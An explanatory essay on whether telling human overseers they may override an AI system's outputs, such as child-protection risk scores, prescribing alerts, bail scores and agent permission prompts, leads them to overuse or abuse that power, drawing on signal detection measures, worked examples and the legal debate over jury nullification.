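# Does telling human overseers that they may override an AI system lead them to misuse that power?

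## What is an overseer's authority to override an AI system, and what would misusing it mean?

In human oversight of AI, people called overseers review what an AI system recommends or does and have the power to change or stop it. An override is an overseer's decision to replace, reverse or disregard the system's output. Hospitals, courts and welfare agencies rely on overseers because errors there can cause serious harm, and rules increasingly require that overseers know they have this power.

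In one large Colorado county, for example, teams of about five social workers meet on weekday mornings to review reports of child abuse and neglect, and decide within minutes which families to investigate. Grimon and Mills (2025, *Better Together?*) ran a trial there from November 2020 to March 2022 in which the teams could see a risk score from 1 to 20 for some of the families. The score reflected a child's likelihood of entering foster care within two years, which was under 0.5% at a score of 1 and 48% at a score of 20. It was based mostly on the family's history with the agency and did not take the current allegation into account. A team could therefore see a high score for a family when the allegation was too weak to meet the legal standard, or a low score when there was a clear report of sexual abuse, which state law requires them to investigate. The teams were free to decide against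 the score. Managers encouraged them to consult it but did not require them to, and nobody was penalized for not using it.

Suppose the managers add "You may override this score" to the screen. The workers already had that power, so the rules have not changed. But the message might lead some of them to set the score aside too readily, or for bad reasons such as a dislike of the family. Or it might help a worker act on a sound doubt that they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

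### Who oversees AI systems in 2026

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-written report on one patient, from the slower work of developers who watch for declining performance and compliance officers who enforce the rules. Overriding a single output is part of real-time oversight, which people do in several quite different ways.

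Some overseers review each decision before it takes effect, as the Colorado teams do. Others step in only on exceptions. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that intervention should be exceptional, since an organisation whose staff must repeatedly correct a system would do better to replace or reconfigure it. Robotaxis are an extreme case of oversight by exception. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control*. By the company's account, quoted in Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi*, these assistants answer requests from the driving software with advice that it "can decide to use or reject". On that account they are humans in the loop with no authority to override. Senator Markey's office,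 which questioned the industry, reports that every company claimed its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but that a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on the claim.

The newest overseers are the users of AI agents, which are programs that carry out many-step tasks such as editing files or sending email. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that these users have to pursue their own goal while judging whether each step is safe. Under the usual controls, described in Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, the user chooses "always allow", "needs approval" or "block" for each kind of action. The article adds that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts, so Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask them to approve a whole plan instead.

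In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how carefully they read permission requests. Just under half (47.7%) said they read them carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. The paper also cites a 93% approval rate for permission prompts among Claude Code users. That rate alone is little evidence of carelessness, since most of the requests may well deserve approval.

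As users gain experience, they also stop checking each action and instead interrupt when something looks wrong, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, a summary of Anthropic's usage data. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same data more cautiously, noting that experienced users do not intervene much more often than novices and that even novices let about 20% of sessions run on automatic approval.

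### Having the power, hearing about it, and being able to use it

Authority is a matter of rules: if the overseer says no, does the outcome change? Notice of authority is an explicit statement to overseers that they may override. Encouragement goes further and urges them to do it. It is easy to slide from one of these to another, so it helps to see four messages that a caseworker might find on the same screen:

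- Silence: "Risk score: 17."
- Instruction to comply: "Risk score: 17. You must follow the score."
- Notice: "Risk score: 17. You may override it."
- Encouragement: "Risk score: 17. Override it whenever you think it right."

The same legal authority could lie behind all four. A worker who reads only the number will guess at their power to override it from other evidence, such as what colleagues do or what happened to the last person who disagreed. An instruction to comply can even mislead workers about that power. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the child-protection hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software labels the highest-risk calls "mandatory screen-in", meaning that the county must investigate. A call worker can still drop such a case if a supervisor approves.

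Notice and encouragement have different effects on the override threshold, meaning how strong an overseer's doubt must be before they act on it. Telling overseers "You may override it" lets them set the threshold themselves, while adding "whenever you think it right" sets it about as low as it can go, because disagreement alone is then enough. An experiment that compares encouragement with silence therefore tests the notice and the lower threshold together, and either could cause a jump in overrides. Studies that give only one group the power to override have a different limitation, because they measure the effect of authority, and a notice doesn't change anyone's authority.

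Workers in real workplaces get mixed messages about how much to rely on an AI system. The Colorado workers had full autonomy, but their managers nudged them towards consulting the score, and their training was built on examples in which the score should not settle the matter. It is hard to say whether this combination encouraged them to follow the score or override it.

Overseers also need to be able to use their authority in practice. Gaube and colleagues list authority as one condition for intervening, along with skill, willingness and a correct grasp of the situation, and add that the intervention must be feasible given the effort, time and cost. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites a stricter test from earlier work. Under that test, overseers are effective only if they have the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own conduct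 (which a tired or drunk overseer lacks), and the motivation to do the job properly. A reviewer with an override button and forty seconds per case has the means to intervene but probably not enough knowledge to recognise a risk.

Telling overseers that they may override the system fixes only one of these failures, which is not knowing that they have the power. The notice should make no difference to overseers who already know this or have no time to act. If it does, they are probably reading more into it, such as a hint that management distrusts the system or a promise that nobody will blame them for disagreeing with it.

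### Overuse, abuse and underuse

"Misuse" covers two different faults, overuse and abuse. Overseers overuse their authority when they override the system more often than their skill and the consequences of errors justify, even if they act in good faith. They abuse it when they override the system for reasons they are not entitled to act on, such as prejudice, favouritism or convenience.

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* gives figures that can illustrate overuse. In its hypothetical hospital, the software diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, and the doctors who review it would get 80% right on their own. For simplicity, this example assumes that each diagnosis is a choice between two answers and that the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the software's. Among 1,000 patients, a doctor who overrides the software at every disagreement will do so 260 times. The doctor will correct the software's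 mistake in 80 of those cases (a right override) and replace a correct diagnosis with a wrong one in the other 180 (a wrong override). Accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, even though the doctor sincerely believed each override was correct.

This doctor would do better with a higher threshold. If they override only when very sure, perhaps 40 times, and are right in 30 of those cases, accuracy rises to 92%.

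A caseworker abuses the authority to override if they drop a report because they know the father, or because an investigation would take up Friday afternoon. The reason for the decision makes it abuse, even if the child turns out to be safe and the decision was correct by luck. An overseer with a sensible threshold will sometimes make a wrong override, which is bad luck rather than misuse. Overseers can also depart from a score without disagreeing with it. As De-Arteaga and colleagues note, risk is one consideration among several in child protection, and a worker may trust the score and still have good reason not to investigate.

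The opposite fault is underuse, which means leaving in place an output that the overseer could and should have overridden. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The participants who approved actions one at a time let through about 40% of the overreaching ones, even though a prompt asking for a yes or no is about as explicit as notice of the power to override can be. People may guard their own money and mail more closely than they did in this simulation.

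Notices can increase overuse even if conscientious reviewers rarely abuse the power, because overuse and abuse are different things. Suppose that after a notice, the careful doctor with 30 right overrides and 10 wrong ones makes 100 overrides, 50 right and 50 wrong. An opponent of notices can correctly say that wrong overrides have risen fivefold and that the doctor now makes as many errors as the software would alone. A defender can say, also correctly, that the doctor caught 20 more errors and that no override came from prejudice or convenience. They disagree over whether 20 more corrections are worth 40 more mistakes, which depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a missed cancer is far worse than an unnecessary scan, the trade could be a good one.

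### Automation bias

Whether more overriding is an improvement depends on whether overseers already rely on the system too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. De-Arteaga and colleagues divide it into errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. Researchers have linked the bias to time pressure and complex tasks, and found less of it among people who must account for their decisions. Mitchell and colleagues add a slower process in which overseers get less practice as the system does more, so their skill has faded by the time they need it to catch a rare failure. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people stop relying on a system after seeing it err, even though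 it outperforms them. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, where someone could in principle check the truth on the spot, and aversion in forecasts of things like sales or reoffending. A notice that raises the override rate (the share of reviewed outputs that overseers override) may well help where automation bias prevails, because the rate is too low to begin with, but it does damage where aversion prevails.

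### Why juries are a useful comparison, and where it fails

Criminal courts have argued for much longer about what happens when officials tell people about a power they already have. Jury nullification is an acquittal by jurors who believe the defendant broke the law but think a conviction would be unjust. Jurors in the United States have this power because prosecutors cannot appeal an acquittal and nobody may punish jurors for their verdict. Judges there generally don't mention it to jurors, partly because of what scholars call the chaos hypothesis, the idea that jurors who hear about the power will decide by emotion and prejudice instead of law.

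That makes juries a close match for the question about the caseworker's screen. Jurors have a real power that courts deliberately don't tell them about, and psychologists have run experiments in which some mock jurors hear a nullification instruction (a judge's statement that they may acquit in this way) and others do not. These experiments vary the notice while keeping the authority fixed, which is the contrast the question requires. The Colorado teams also resembled most criminal juries in having to deliberate until they agreed.

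However, overriding an AI differs greatly from jury nullification. A juror who nullifies accepts the facts but overrules a law on moral grounds, in a single case, without giving reasons, and no court can reverse the acquittal. An AI overseer mostly corrects factual errors, does so repeatedly, and leaves a record that a supervisor can check against outcomes. Repetition lets overseers learn from their mistakes, but it can also bore them. Nullification can only spare a defendant, whereas an override can also burden someone, as when a team disregards a low score and sends an investigator to a family's home.

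We should therefore learn more about abuse than about overuse from jury experiments. They can show whether a notice lets prejudice affect decisions, but not whether it makes people worse at spotting a machine's errors, because a juror who accepts the facts and rejects the law isn't looking for errors. The comparison is strongest for overrides with a moral element, such as when a caseworker believes the score but thinks an investigation would do the family more harm than good. It is much weaker when a doctor reads a scan differently from the system.

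## How can misuse of an override be measured?

If the Colorado managers added "You may override this score" to the screen and the teams' override rate then doubled from 5% to 10%, the increase alone would not show that the notice had led to misuse. A 10% override rate is compatible with both excellent and terrible reviewing. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. One overseer might override exactly those 100 and leave no errors. Another might override 100 outputs at random, correcting about 10 errors and spoiling about 90 right outputs. About 180 errors would then remain, compared with 100 if no one had overridden the AI.

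Hospital records contain real cases of override misuse. Prescribing software alerts doctors to drug orders that might harm the patient, and doctors can override the alert. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of such alerts and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. In one study, doctors overrode 78.2% of alerts about doses for patients with kidney problems, and reviewers judged only 29.4% of those overrides appropriate. In another, doctors overrode 83% of allergy alerts for inpatients, and reviewers judged 96.5% of the overrides appropriate.

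Whether high override rates in hospitals are evidence of failure depends on how good the alerts are. Most people assume they are, but *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), a paper by company researchers, argues that this is "exactly wrong" because each override carries information about what an expert would do instead. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that only 28 of 382 sampled alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant. The sample covered drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts may be higher overall.

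Low override rates are as ambiguous as high ones. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, warns in *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, the law may treat their decisions as fully automated. Evidence of genuine assessment is important because frequent agreement may be justified, as with Claude Code's permission prompts.

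### Four measures

It takes at least four numbers to judge how well people use an override:

- The override rate: overrides divided by all reviewed outputs.
- The share of overrides that are wrong: wrong overrides divided by all overrides.
- The share of AI errors caught: right overrides divided by all the AI's errors.
- The final error cost compared with the AI alone: the harm from all errors that remain after review, set against the harm if nobody had reviewed anything.

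An overseer can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, someone who correctly overrides the AI once a year has no wrong overrides but catches almost none of the AI's errors.

Hospital researchers often measure only whether overrides were appropriate. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, the source of the kidney figures, checked a sample of 300 overrides against patients' charts and calculated the share that were appropriate. The reviewers did not know how often each doctor overrode alerts, so a doctor's reputation could not sway them. But a sample of only overrides leaves out alerts that doctors should have overridden and didn't. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* dealt with this by sampling 182 alerts that doctors had not overridden along with 200 that they had.

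The comparison with the AI alone is the most demanding of the four. Gaube and colleagues distinguish oversight that detects errors from oversight that achieves "synergy", where the human and the AI together do better than either would alone. The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2025), cautions that adding a human does not by itself ensure better outcomes. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, paid people to judge whether statements were true while seeing an AI's estimate. These people were less accurate than the AI alone when it was confident, but their judgment was useful when it was uncertain. An average over all cases can hide this difference, so it makes sense to make the comparison separately for confident and uncertain outputs.

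Final cost also defines overuse. Overseers overuse their authority if a higher override threshold would reduce the final cost, and underuse it if a lower one would. None of the four measures detects abuse, which depends on the overseer's reasons.

### Skill and threshold

Two overseers with the same override rate may differ in how well they spot errors or in how readily they act on doubt. Signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a signal from noise, measures the two separately. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI.

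In this theory, each output gives the overseer some amount of doubt. Wrong outputs tend to cause more doubt than right ones, but some right outputs cause more doubt than some wrong ones. Skill (d′) is the difference between the average doubt on wrong outputs and on right ones, measured in standard deviations. An overseer with a d′ of zero can't tell wrong outputs from right ones. The overseer overrides when the doubt reaches their threshold.

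Researchers can estimate an overseer's skill at telling right outputs from wrong ones using H, the share of wrong outputs the overseer overrides, and F, the share of right outputs they override. Skill is then d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. In one condition of *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. So they rejected 39% of wrong suggestions and 23% of right ones, for a d′ of about 0.46. That is poor, although the AI had low confidence on these questions.

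If p is the AI's error rate, the override rate is pH + (1 − p)F, so many different pairs of H and F produce the same override rate.

Telling overseers that they may override an AI system plausibly lowers the amount of doubt they need before they do so. Overseers who are unsure whether they may disagree will probably wait until they have a strong doubt, and telling them removes that reason to wait. It does not help them see which outputs are wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) accordingly lists overseers' knowledge that they may override separately from their competence, which it says requires training on cases where the system is known to be wrong.

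Research on misinformation shows how greater scepticism can be mistaken for better judgement. In an online game called Bad News, players learn the tricks of misinformation by spreading it, and early studies found that they rated fake headlines as less reliable afterwards. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) describes a re-analysis that measured players' ability to tell true news from false separately from their general scepticism. In all but two cases, the game had made players more sceptical of all news, including true news, without improving that ability. The paper's own experiment, with 150 Indian participants, found no change in either. A test of an override notice that counts only the AI errors people catch could likewise mistake a general distrust of the AI for skill at spotting its errors.

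How an output is presented can also shift the threshold for rejecting it. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five AI models checked restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error. Each recommendation came with an account of how it had already been checked, and the researchers varied how detailed that account was. The models caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of detail. But as the account grew more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model rejected rose from 58% to 96%. People may react differently.

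Skill can change too. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* reports that people judged 69.6% of headlines correctly under time pressure and 72.7% without it, and that the whole difference came from lower skill. A notice could conceivably raise skill by making overseers look harder, since they have little reason to study a file if they believe they can't change the decision. It is therefore better to measure skill before and after a notice than to assume it stays the same.

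### A worked example

In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 outputs are wrong. The overseer's doubt follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for right outputs and on 2 for wrong ones, so d′ is 2. For simplicity, we assume that overriding a wrong output always replaces it with a right one.

With a doubt threshold of 2, the overseer catches half of the 100 wrong outputs. Only 2.3% of correct outputs reach that threshold, so the overseer wrongly overrides about 20 of the 900. That leaves about 70 errors, 50 missed and 20 new, compared with 100 for the AI alone.

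Now suppose a notice lowers the threshold to 1. The overseer catches 84 errors instead of 50 but also overrides 143 right outputs. The final outputs contain about 159 errors, more than they would with no overseer. The overseer is as skilled as before but, if all errors do equal harm, now overuses the override. This is not abuse, because the overseer acts in good faith throughout.

The conclusion changes if a missed error counts as 10 units of harm and a wrong override as 1. Total harm is then about 520 at the higher threshold and 301 at the lower one, so the notice has helped a great deal. The lower threshold leads to 34 more corrections and 122 more wrong overrides, so it is worthwhile if a missed error does more than about 3.6 times as much harm as a wrong override.

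A less skilled overseer, whose doubt about wrong outputs follows N(1,1), leaves about 105 errors at a threshold of 2 and 193 at a threshold of 1. Both results are worse than using the AI alone if all errors count equally. The table gives the measures for both overseers, rounded after calculation.

| Overseer | Override rate | Overrides that are wrong | AI errors caught | Errors left | Cost if a missed error counts as 10 |
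|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (AI alone) | 0% | – | 0% | 100 | 1,000 |
| Skilled, threshold 2 | 7% | 29% | 50% | 70 | 520 |
| Skilled, threshold 1 | 23% | 63% | 84% | 159 | 301 |
| Less skilled, threshold 2 | 4% | 56% | 16% | 105 | 862 |
| Less skilled, threshold 1 | 19% | 74% | 50% | 193 | 643 |

The less skilled overseer with the low threshold catches as many errors as the skilled one with the high threshold, but makes seven times as many wrong overrides. A manager who looked only at errors caught would rate them equally.

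### Where the threshold should be

The best threshold depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm each kind of error does. An override is worth making when the expected harm from leaving the output alone exceeds the expected harm from changing it. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) expresses the threshold as a likelihood ratio, which here means how many times more likely this amount of doubt is when the output is wrong than when it is right. The overseer should override when

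likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a wrong override / cost of a missed error),

where p is again the AI's error rate. The first term on the right is the odds that an output is right before the overseer has looked at it. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time and all errors cost the same, the odds are 9 to 1, so the overseer's doubt has to be at least nine times more typical of wrong outputs than of right ones. For the skilled overseer, this means a threshold of about 2.1. If a missed error costs ten times as much, the required ratio falls to 0.9 and the best threshold to about 0.95. The thresholds of 2 and 1 in the example were therefore each close to ideal for one set of costs and badly wrong for the other.

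A less skilled overseer should sometimes override more often than a skilled one. If a missed error and a needless override are equally harmful, the less skilled overseer should override only about 8 outputs in 1,000, which will save only about one error. But if a missed error is ten times as harmful, that overseer should override about 385 outputs, compared with 240 for the skilled one, because someone who can barely tell good outputs from bad has to override many good ones to catch enough of the bad.

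The best threshold also rises as the AI improves. If the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the 1,000 outputs contain only 10 errors. A skilled overseer who keeps the threshold at 2 will catch 5 of them but override about 23 correct outputs, leaving 28 errors instead of the 10 the AI would have made alone. An overseer whose habits were sensible with an earlier system can therefore overuse the override with a better one.

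A single threshold may not suit all the outputs of even one system. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) points out that people who work with a warning system should use two thresholds, one for when it raises an alarm and one for when it does not. If 30% of its alarms and 2% of its all-clears are wrong, and both kinds of mistaken decision are equally harmful, the required likelihood ratio is about 2.3 for dismissing an alarm and 49 for overruling an all-clear. Overseers cannot learn of this difference from a notice that reads only "You may override".

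The model depends on two assumptions that often fail. One is that overriding a wrong output produces a right one. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people who rejected a wrong suggestion gave the right answer only 28.9% of the time. The other is that stronger doubt is always better evidence of an error. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) tested AI models that could overturn an answer if enough of their attempts agreed on a different one. Requiring more agreement made overrides rarer but not consistently better. In one setting, the share of overrides that corrected an error fell from 84% to 54% when the rule required unanimity, although the unanimous overrides involved only five questions.

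### When nobody can see the right answer

In the worked example, someone knows which outputs were wrong. Courts and welfare agencies often never find out, because the decision determines what they can observe. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. For example, a judge who releases a defendant will learn whether that person comes to court, but if the judge detains the defendant, nobody will learn whether they would have come if released.

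When a judge overrules a recommendation to detain and the defendant disappears, court records show a mistake. They cannot show one when a judge overrules a recommendation to release, because the detained defendant has no chance to disappear. A judge who overrode the system only to detain people would therefore appear to have made no mistakes.

Child protection has the same difficulty. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes that some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, are visible only for families that the agency investigated. The decision can also change the outcome. If a team overrides a low risk score and its visit prevents harm to a child, the records will show a low-risk family and no harm, so a correct override will look like an unnecessary visit.

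Researchers can estimate what detained defendants would have done from released defendants with similar files, but the estimates may be wrong because judges see things that the files leave out, such as how someone behaves in the courtroom. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) identifies this extra information as a further complication. Two defendants with similar files may have looked quite different to the judge, who released one of them for that reason.

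Random assignment solves part of the problem. When 2,000 defendants are divided at random between judges who have received a notice and judges who have not, about the same number in each half would come to court if released. If 700 people in the half without the notice are released and come to court, but only 670 in the other half, the judges with the notice must have detained about 30 more people who would have come to court. Nobody can say which 30, but the difference is enough to compare the two groups of judges. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) used this reasoning in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, which reports a bail experiment that randomised whether a judge saw a risk score. The same data give only a range for how the AI would have done on its own, because nobody observes whether people whom the AI would have released but the judge detained would have come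 to court.

### Goals and motives missing from the records

Even a complete record may measure the wrong outcome. Courts want to know whether someone will commit a crime, but they can usually record only whether the police arrest them. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* cites evidence that the gap between offending and arrest is not random. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, a judge who correctly allows for this when overriding a score may look less accurate than the score when both are checked against arrests.

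Overseers may also override a score to serve goals that it leaves out. If a judge releases a high-risk defendant who is the only carer of a small child, and the defendant then misses court, the override will be recorded as wrong even though the judge did not misjudge the risk. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, therefore call for "specifying the scope of payoff functions", which means stating every harm and benefit that counts in the decision. Researchers should do this before they look at the overrides. Otherwise they may measure obedience to the system, or excuse every bad override by citing a goal that nobody had mentioned.

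Motives are even harder to measure. In *Human review*, the ICO tells organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them. These logs are useful, but they rely on what overseers choose to write, and a caseworker who drops a report to keep Friday afternoon free is unlikely to record that reason. Poly and colleagues found that doctors' most common reasons for overriding were "will monitor" and "patients have tolerated before", and in some of the studies doctors could choose "other" without explaining.

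Researchers can look for abuse by comparing how overseers treat cases that differ only in something that should not matter. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes an experiment in which judges read about a defendant's offence, criminal record and social background, and some also saw a risk estimate. Seeing the estimate reduced the chance of prison from 59.5% to 44.4% for affluent defendants and increased it from 45.8% to 61.2% for relatively poor ones. Mock-jury researchers use the same method to test whether a nullification instruction lets prejudice influence the verdict. To detect overrides made for convenience, researchers could check whether overseers drop more reports late on Fridays than on Tuesday mornings.

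Comparisons like these reveal patterns across many decisions, but not the motive behind any one of them. Some of the judges may have sincerely believed that poverty makes reoffending more likely. Written cases ensure that the judges have no information that the researchers lack. But because nobody goes to prison, judges may answer more carelessly or more virtuously than they would in court.

### The experiment that would answer the question

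The ideal experiment would take working overseers who all have the same authority to override the AI system and randomly assign some of them to see a notice saying that they may. The rest would see the same screen without the notice. A button labelled "Override" would itself tell both groups that they may override, so both could instead enter their response in a box marked "Your decision". A third group could receive encouragement instead of the plain notice.

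Researchers would do best to assign whole offices rather than individuals, because colleagues talk, and to run the trial for months, because the effect of a new message may wear off. They should also find out which overseers already knew they could override the system. They would have to ask after the trial, or ask only a random sample at the start, because the question reveals that overseers can override it.

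The outputs would include seeded errors, which are wrong outputs that the researchers plant among the real ones. The researchers would know the right answers for these cases, which avoids the selective labels problem. Chen and colleagues' study is a good template because each of its tasks had one correct version and one that broke exactly one requirement, and the researchers changed only the presentation. But the evidence against each planted error was always on the screen, which helps to explain why the models caught nearly all of them. A test for human overseers would also need subtle errors, and its errors would have to appear about as often as the real system makes them, because people who see a mistake in every other case will become suspicious with or without a notice. In child protection, a second reviewer would have to intercept the planted cases before anyone acted on them.

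An experiment would need nearly 400 seeded errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of errors caught from 50% to 60%. If 10% of outputs contained errors, each group would have to review nearly 4,000 outputs. The real number would be higher because one person's decisions resemble each other.

Existing experiments and proposals already cover parts of such a test. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments that used signal detection to measure how well people validate information that an AI has extracted. In *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, published in The Parliament Magazine, a researcher calls for every high-risk use of AI to be tested for whether people follow the AI's good advice and correct its bad advice. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading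 information to see whether their input is meaningful.

To detect abuse, the researchers would also plant matched files, identical except for a detail such as the family's name or neighbourhood, and give each version to different overseers. They would decide in advance how much weight to give each kind of error.

If overseers with the notice caught more errors but also made more wrong overrides, and their d′ stayed the same, the notice would only have lowered their threshold for overriding. Whether that was overuse would depend on how bad wrong overrides are compared with missed errors. A higher d′ would suggest that the notice had made overseers check more carefully. If they treated the matched files more unequally than overseers without the notice did, the notice would have increased abuse, even if total errors had fallen.

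## What are the arguments for and against telling people they hold such a power?

Lawyers argued about whether to tell jurors they held such a power long before anyone ran an experiment on it. In 1670 a London jury refused to convict two Quakers, William Penn and William Mead, of preaching to an unlawful assembly. The court locked the jurors up without food for two nights and fined them for acquitting, according to an Old Bailey tablet quoted in *The Penn Cases* (1929). One juror, Edward Bushell, challenged his imprisonment and won, and Bushell's Case has protected jurors from punishment for their verdicts ever since. The US Supreme Court took a narrower view of jurors' rights in *Sparf & Hansen v. U S* (1895), the appeal of two sailors convicted of murdering their ship's second mate. The trial judge had conceded that the jury might have the power to convict them of a lesser crime, but had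 said that nothing in the case justified it. Justice Harlan approved, writing that criminal juries have a duty to accept the law as the judge states it, and that the public would be in danger if they became "a law unto themselves". Acquittals stayed final, so jurors could still acquit against the law, but they had no right to hear about that power from the judge.

The modern arguments come from *United States v. Dougherty* (1972), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The defendants had damaged property of the Dow Chemical Company in protest at the Vietnam War, and they didn't deny it. They wanted the trial judge to tell the jurors that they could acquit anyway. He refused, stopped the defence from arguing the point, and told the jurors that sincere religious motives were no defence. The appeals court reversed the convictions because he had wrongly prevented the defendants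 from representing themselves, but it upheld his refusal to give the instruction by two votes to one. Judge Leventhal wrote for the majority and Chief Judge Bazelon dissented.

### The speed-limit argument

Leventhal accepted that juries have the power and admired some of their uses of it, such as acquitting people prosecuted under the fugitive slave laws. He worried about what would happen if judges announced it, and explained why with a comparison to driving:

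1. Where the posted limit is 60 mph, people drive 10 or even 15 mph faster, and everyone understands that the authorities will tolerate this.
2. The posted limit still holds their speed down, because they use it as a point of reference.
3. A sign reading "Drive as fast as you think appropriate" would take that reference away.
4. So people would drive substantially faster.

In the comparison, jurors are the drivers and the judge's statement of the law is the posted speed limit. Jurors already depart from the law sometimes, and Leventhal expected them to do so "more often and casually" if a judge told them they could.

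Horowitz, Kerr and Niedermeier (2001), in *Jury Nullification*, call this fear the "chaos" hypothesis. In their version of the comparison, the authorities raise the limit from 65 to 75, the speed at which people already drive, and drivers then go faster still. That conclusion needs the extra premise that drivers exceed any limit by about the same margin. Some probably do, but a driver who does 75 because it feels safe has no reason to speed up when it becomes legal. If jurors acquit against the law only when a conviction would appal them, official permission might likewise change very little.

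Leventhal's own version needs no fixed margin, only the premise that the limit is holding people back now, which is surely true of many drivers. But his imaginary sign is a poor match for a notice telling overseers that they may override a system. A closer match would be "Limit 60. No tickets below 75." Drivers who hadn't known about the tolerance might speed up to 75, but they would still have a number to go by. An overseer who reads "Risk score: 17. You may override it" also still has the 17. Leventhal's sign is more like a screen with no score, or the message "Override it whenever you think it right".

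Drivers also gain by speeding because they arrive sooner, whereas a juror who acquits against the law gains only a clear conscience. AI overseers vary in whether they gain from overriding. A caseworker who overrides a high score and drops the report saves the agency an investigation, and may save themselves work too. A clerk who has to fill in a form and justify each override to a manager will find it easier to agree with the system. The comparison with driving is therefore most convincing where overriding is the easier option.

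Even if the argument works, it shows only that people will use the power more, not that they will use it for worse reasons, although Horowitz and colleagues' version of the hypothesis includes both claims. Leventhal conceded that the warnings of anarchy he had quoted from another judge might be somewhat exaggerated, but he still thought the danger was significant.

Maryland and Indiana offered a rough test, because their constitutions make jurors judges of the law in criminal cases. Maryland judges told juries that they could accept or reject what the judge said about the law. Hreno (2013), in *Jury Nullification and the Bad Faith Juror*, notes that neither state is known for anarchy in its courts, though he admits he has no figures. Leventhal had cited a national commission that in 1931 found the most satisfaction with juries in places that limited them to deciding the facts. Both observations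 are weak evidence. The Maryland instruction also never mentioned acquittal, so some jurors may not have realised what the judge was telling them.

### Can a safeguard depend on silence?

Leventhal, writing for the majority, defended not telling jurors about the power. He thought they already know they can depart from the judge's instructions, because they learn it from novels, films, newspapers and conversation. He even saw a hint in the instructions themselves, because judges tell jurors that they must acquit if they have a reasonable doubt but, he wrote, never explicitly tell them that they must convict if they have none.

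On this account, silence limits how often jurors acquit against the judge's instructions, because those who have to think of it for themselves will do it only when they feel very strongly. In the terms used for AI overseers, silence keeps the override threshold high. Leventhal admitted that some jurors who are not told of the power may feel bound to convict against their conscience, but he thought this less dangerous than removing the constraint by telling them.

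Bazelon replied that the majority could not "have the argument both ways". If knowing about the power leads jurors to abuse it, courts should question potential jurors and exclude those who know. If it is good for jurors to know, judges should tell them all, instead of relying on a jury to include someone educated and astute enough to work it out.

Leventhal could answer that he feared giving approval, and he did write that an explicit instruction conveys "implied approval". A person who knows they can get away with something may still hesitate, then stop hesitating when someone in charge says it is fine. His position is therefore consistent, but it depends on jurors really knowing about the power. The judge's silence keeps a juror who has never heard of the power from using it at all, rather than just making them more hesitant, and that juror may convict someone whom a better-informed juror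 would have acquitted.

Jurors in some courtrooms also don't get the hint that Leventhal relied on. Judges there tell them that they "must" convict if the prosecution has proved guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, which implies that they have no power to acquit in that case. The jury researcher Shari Diamond objects to this instruction in *When Ethics and Empirics are Entwined*.

Silence is an even weaker safeguard for AI systems than for juries. Most jurors serve on only one case, but a caseworker may see thousands of scores over several years, hear colleagues talk about the ones they ignored, and learn that those colleagues faced no consequences. Experienced staff will then know they can override the system, while newcomers, who may most need permission to speak up, will not. Managers who rely on silence also can't train staff to override well, because teaching them when to override would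 reveal that they may.

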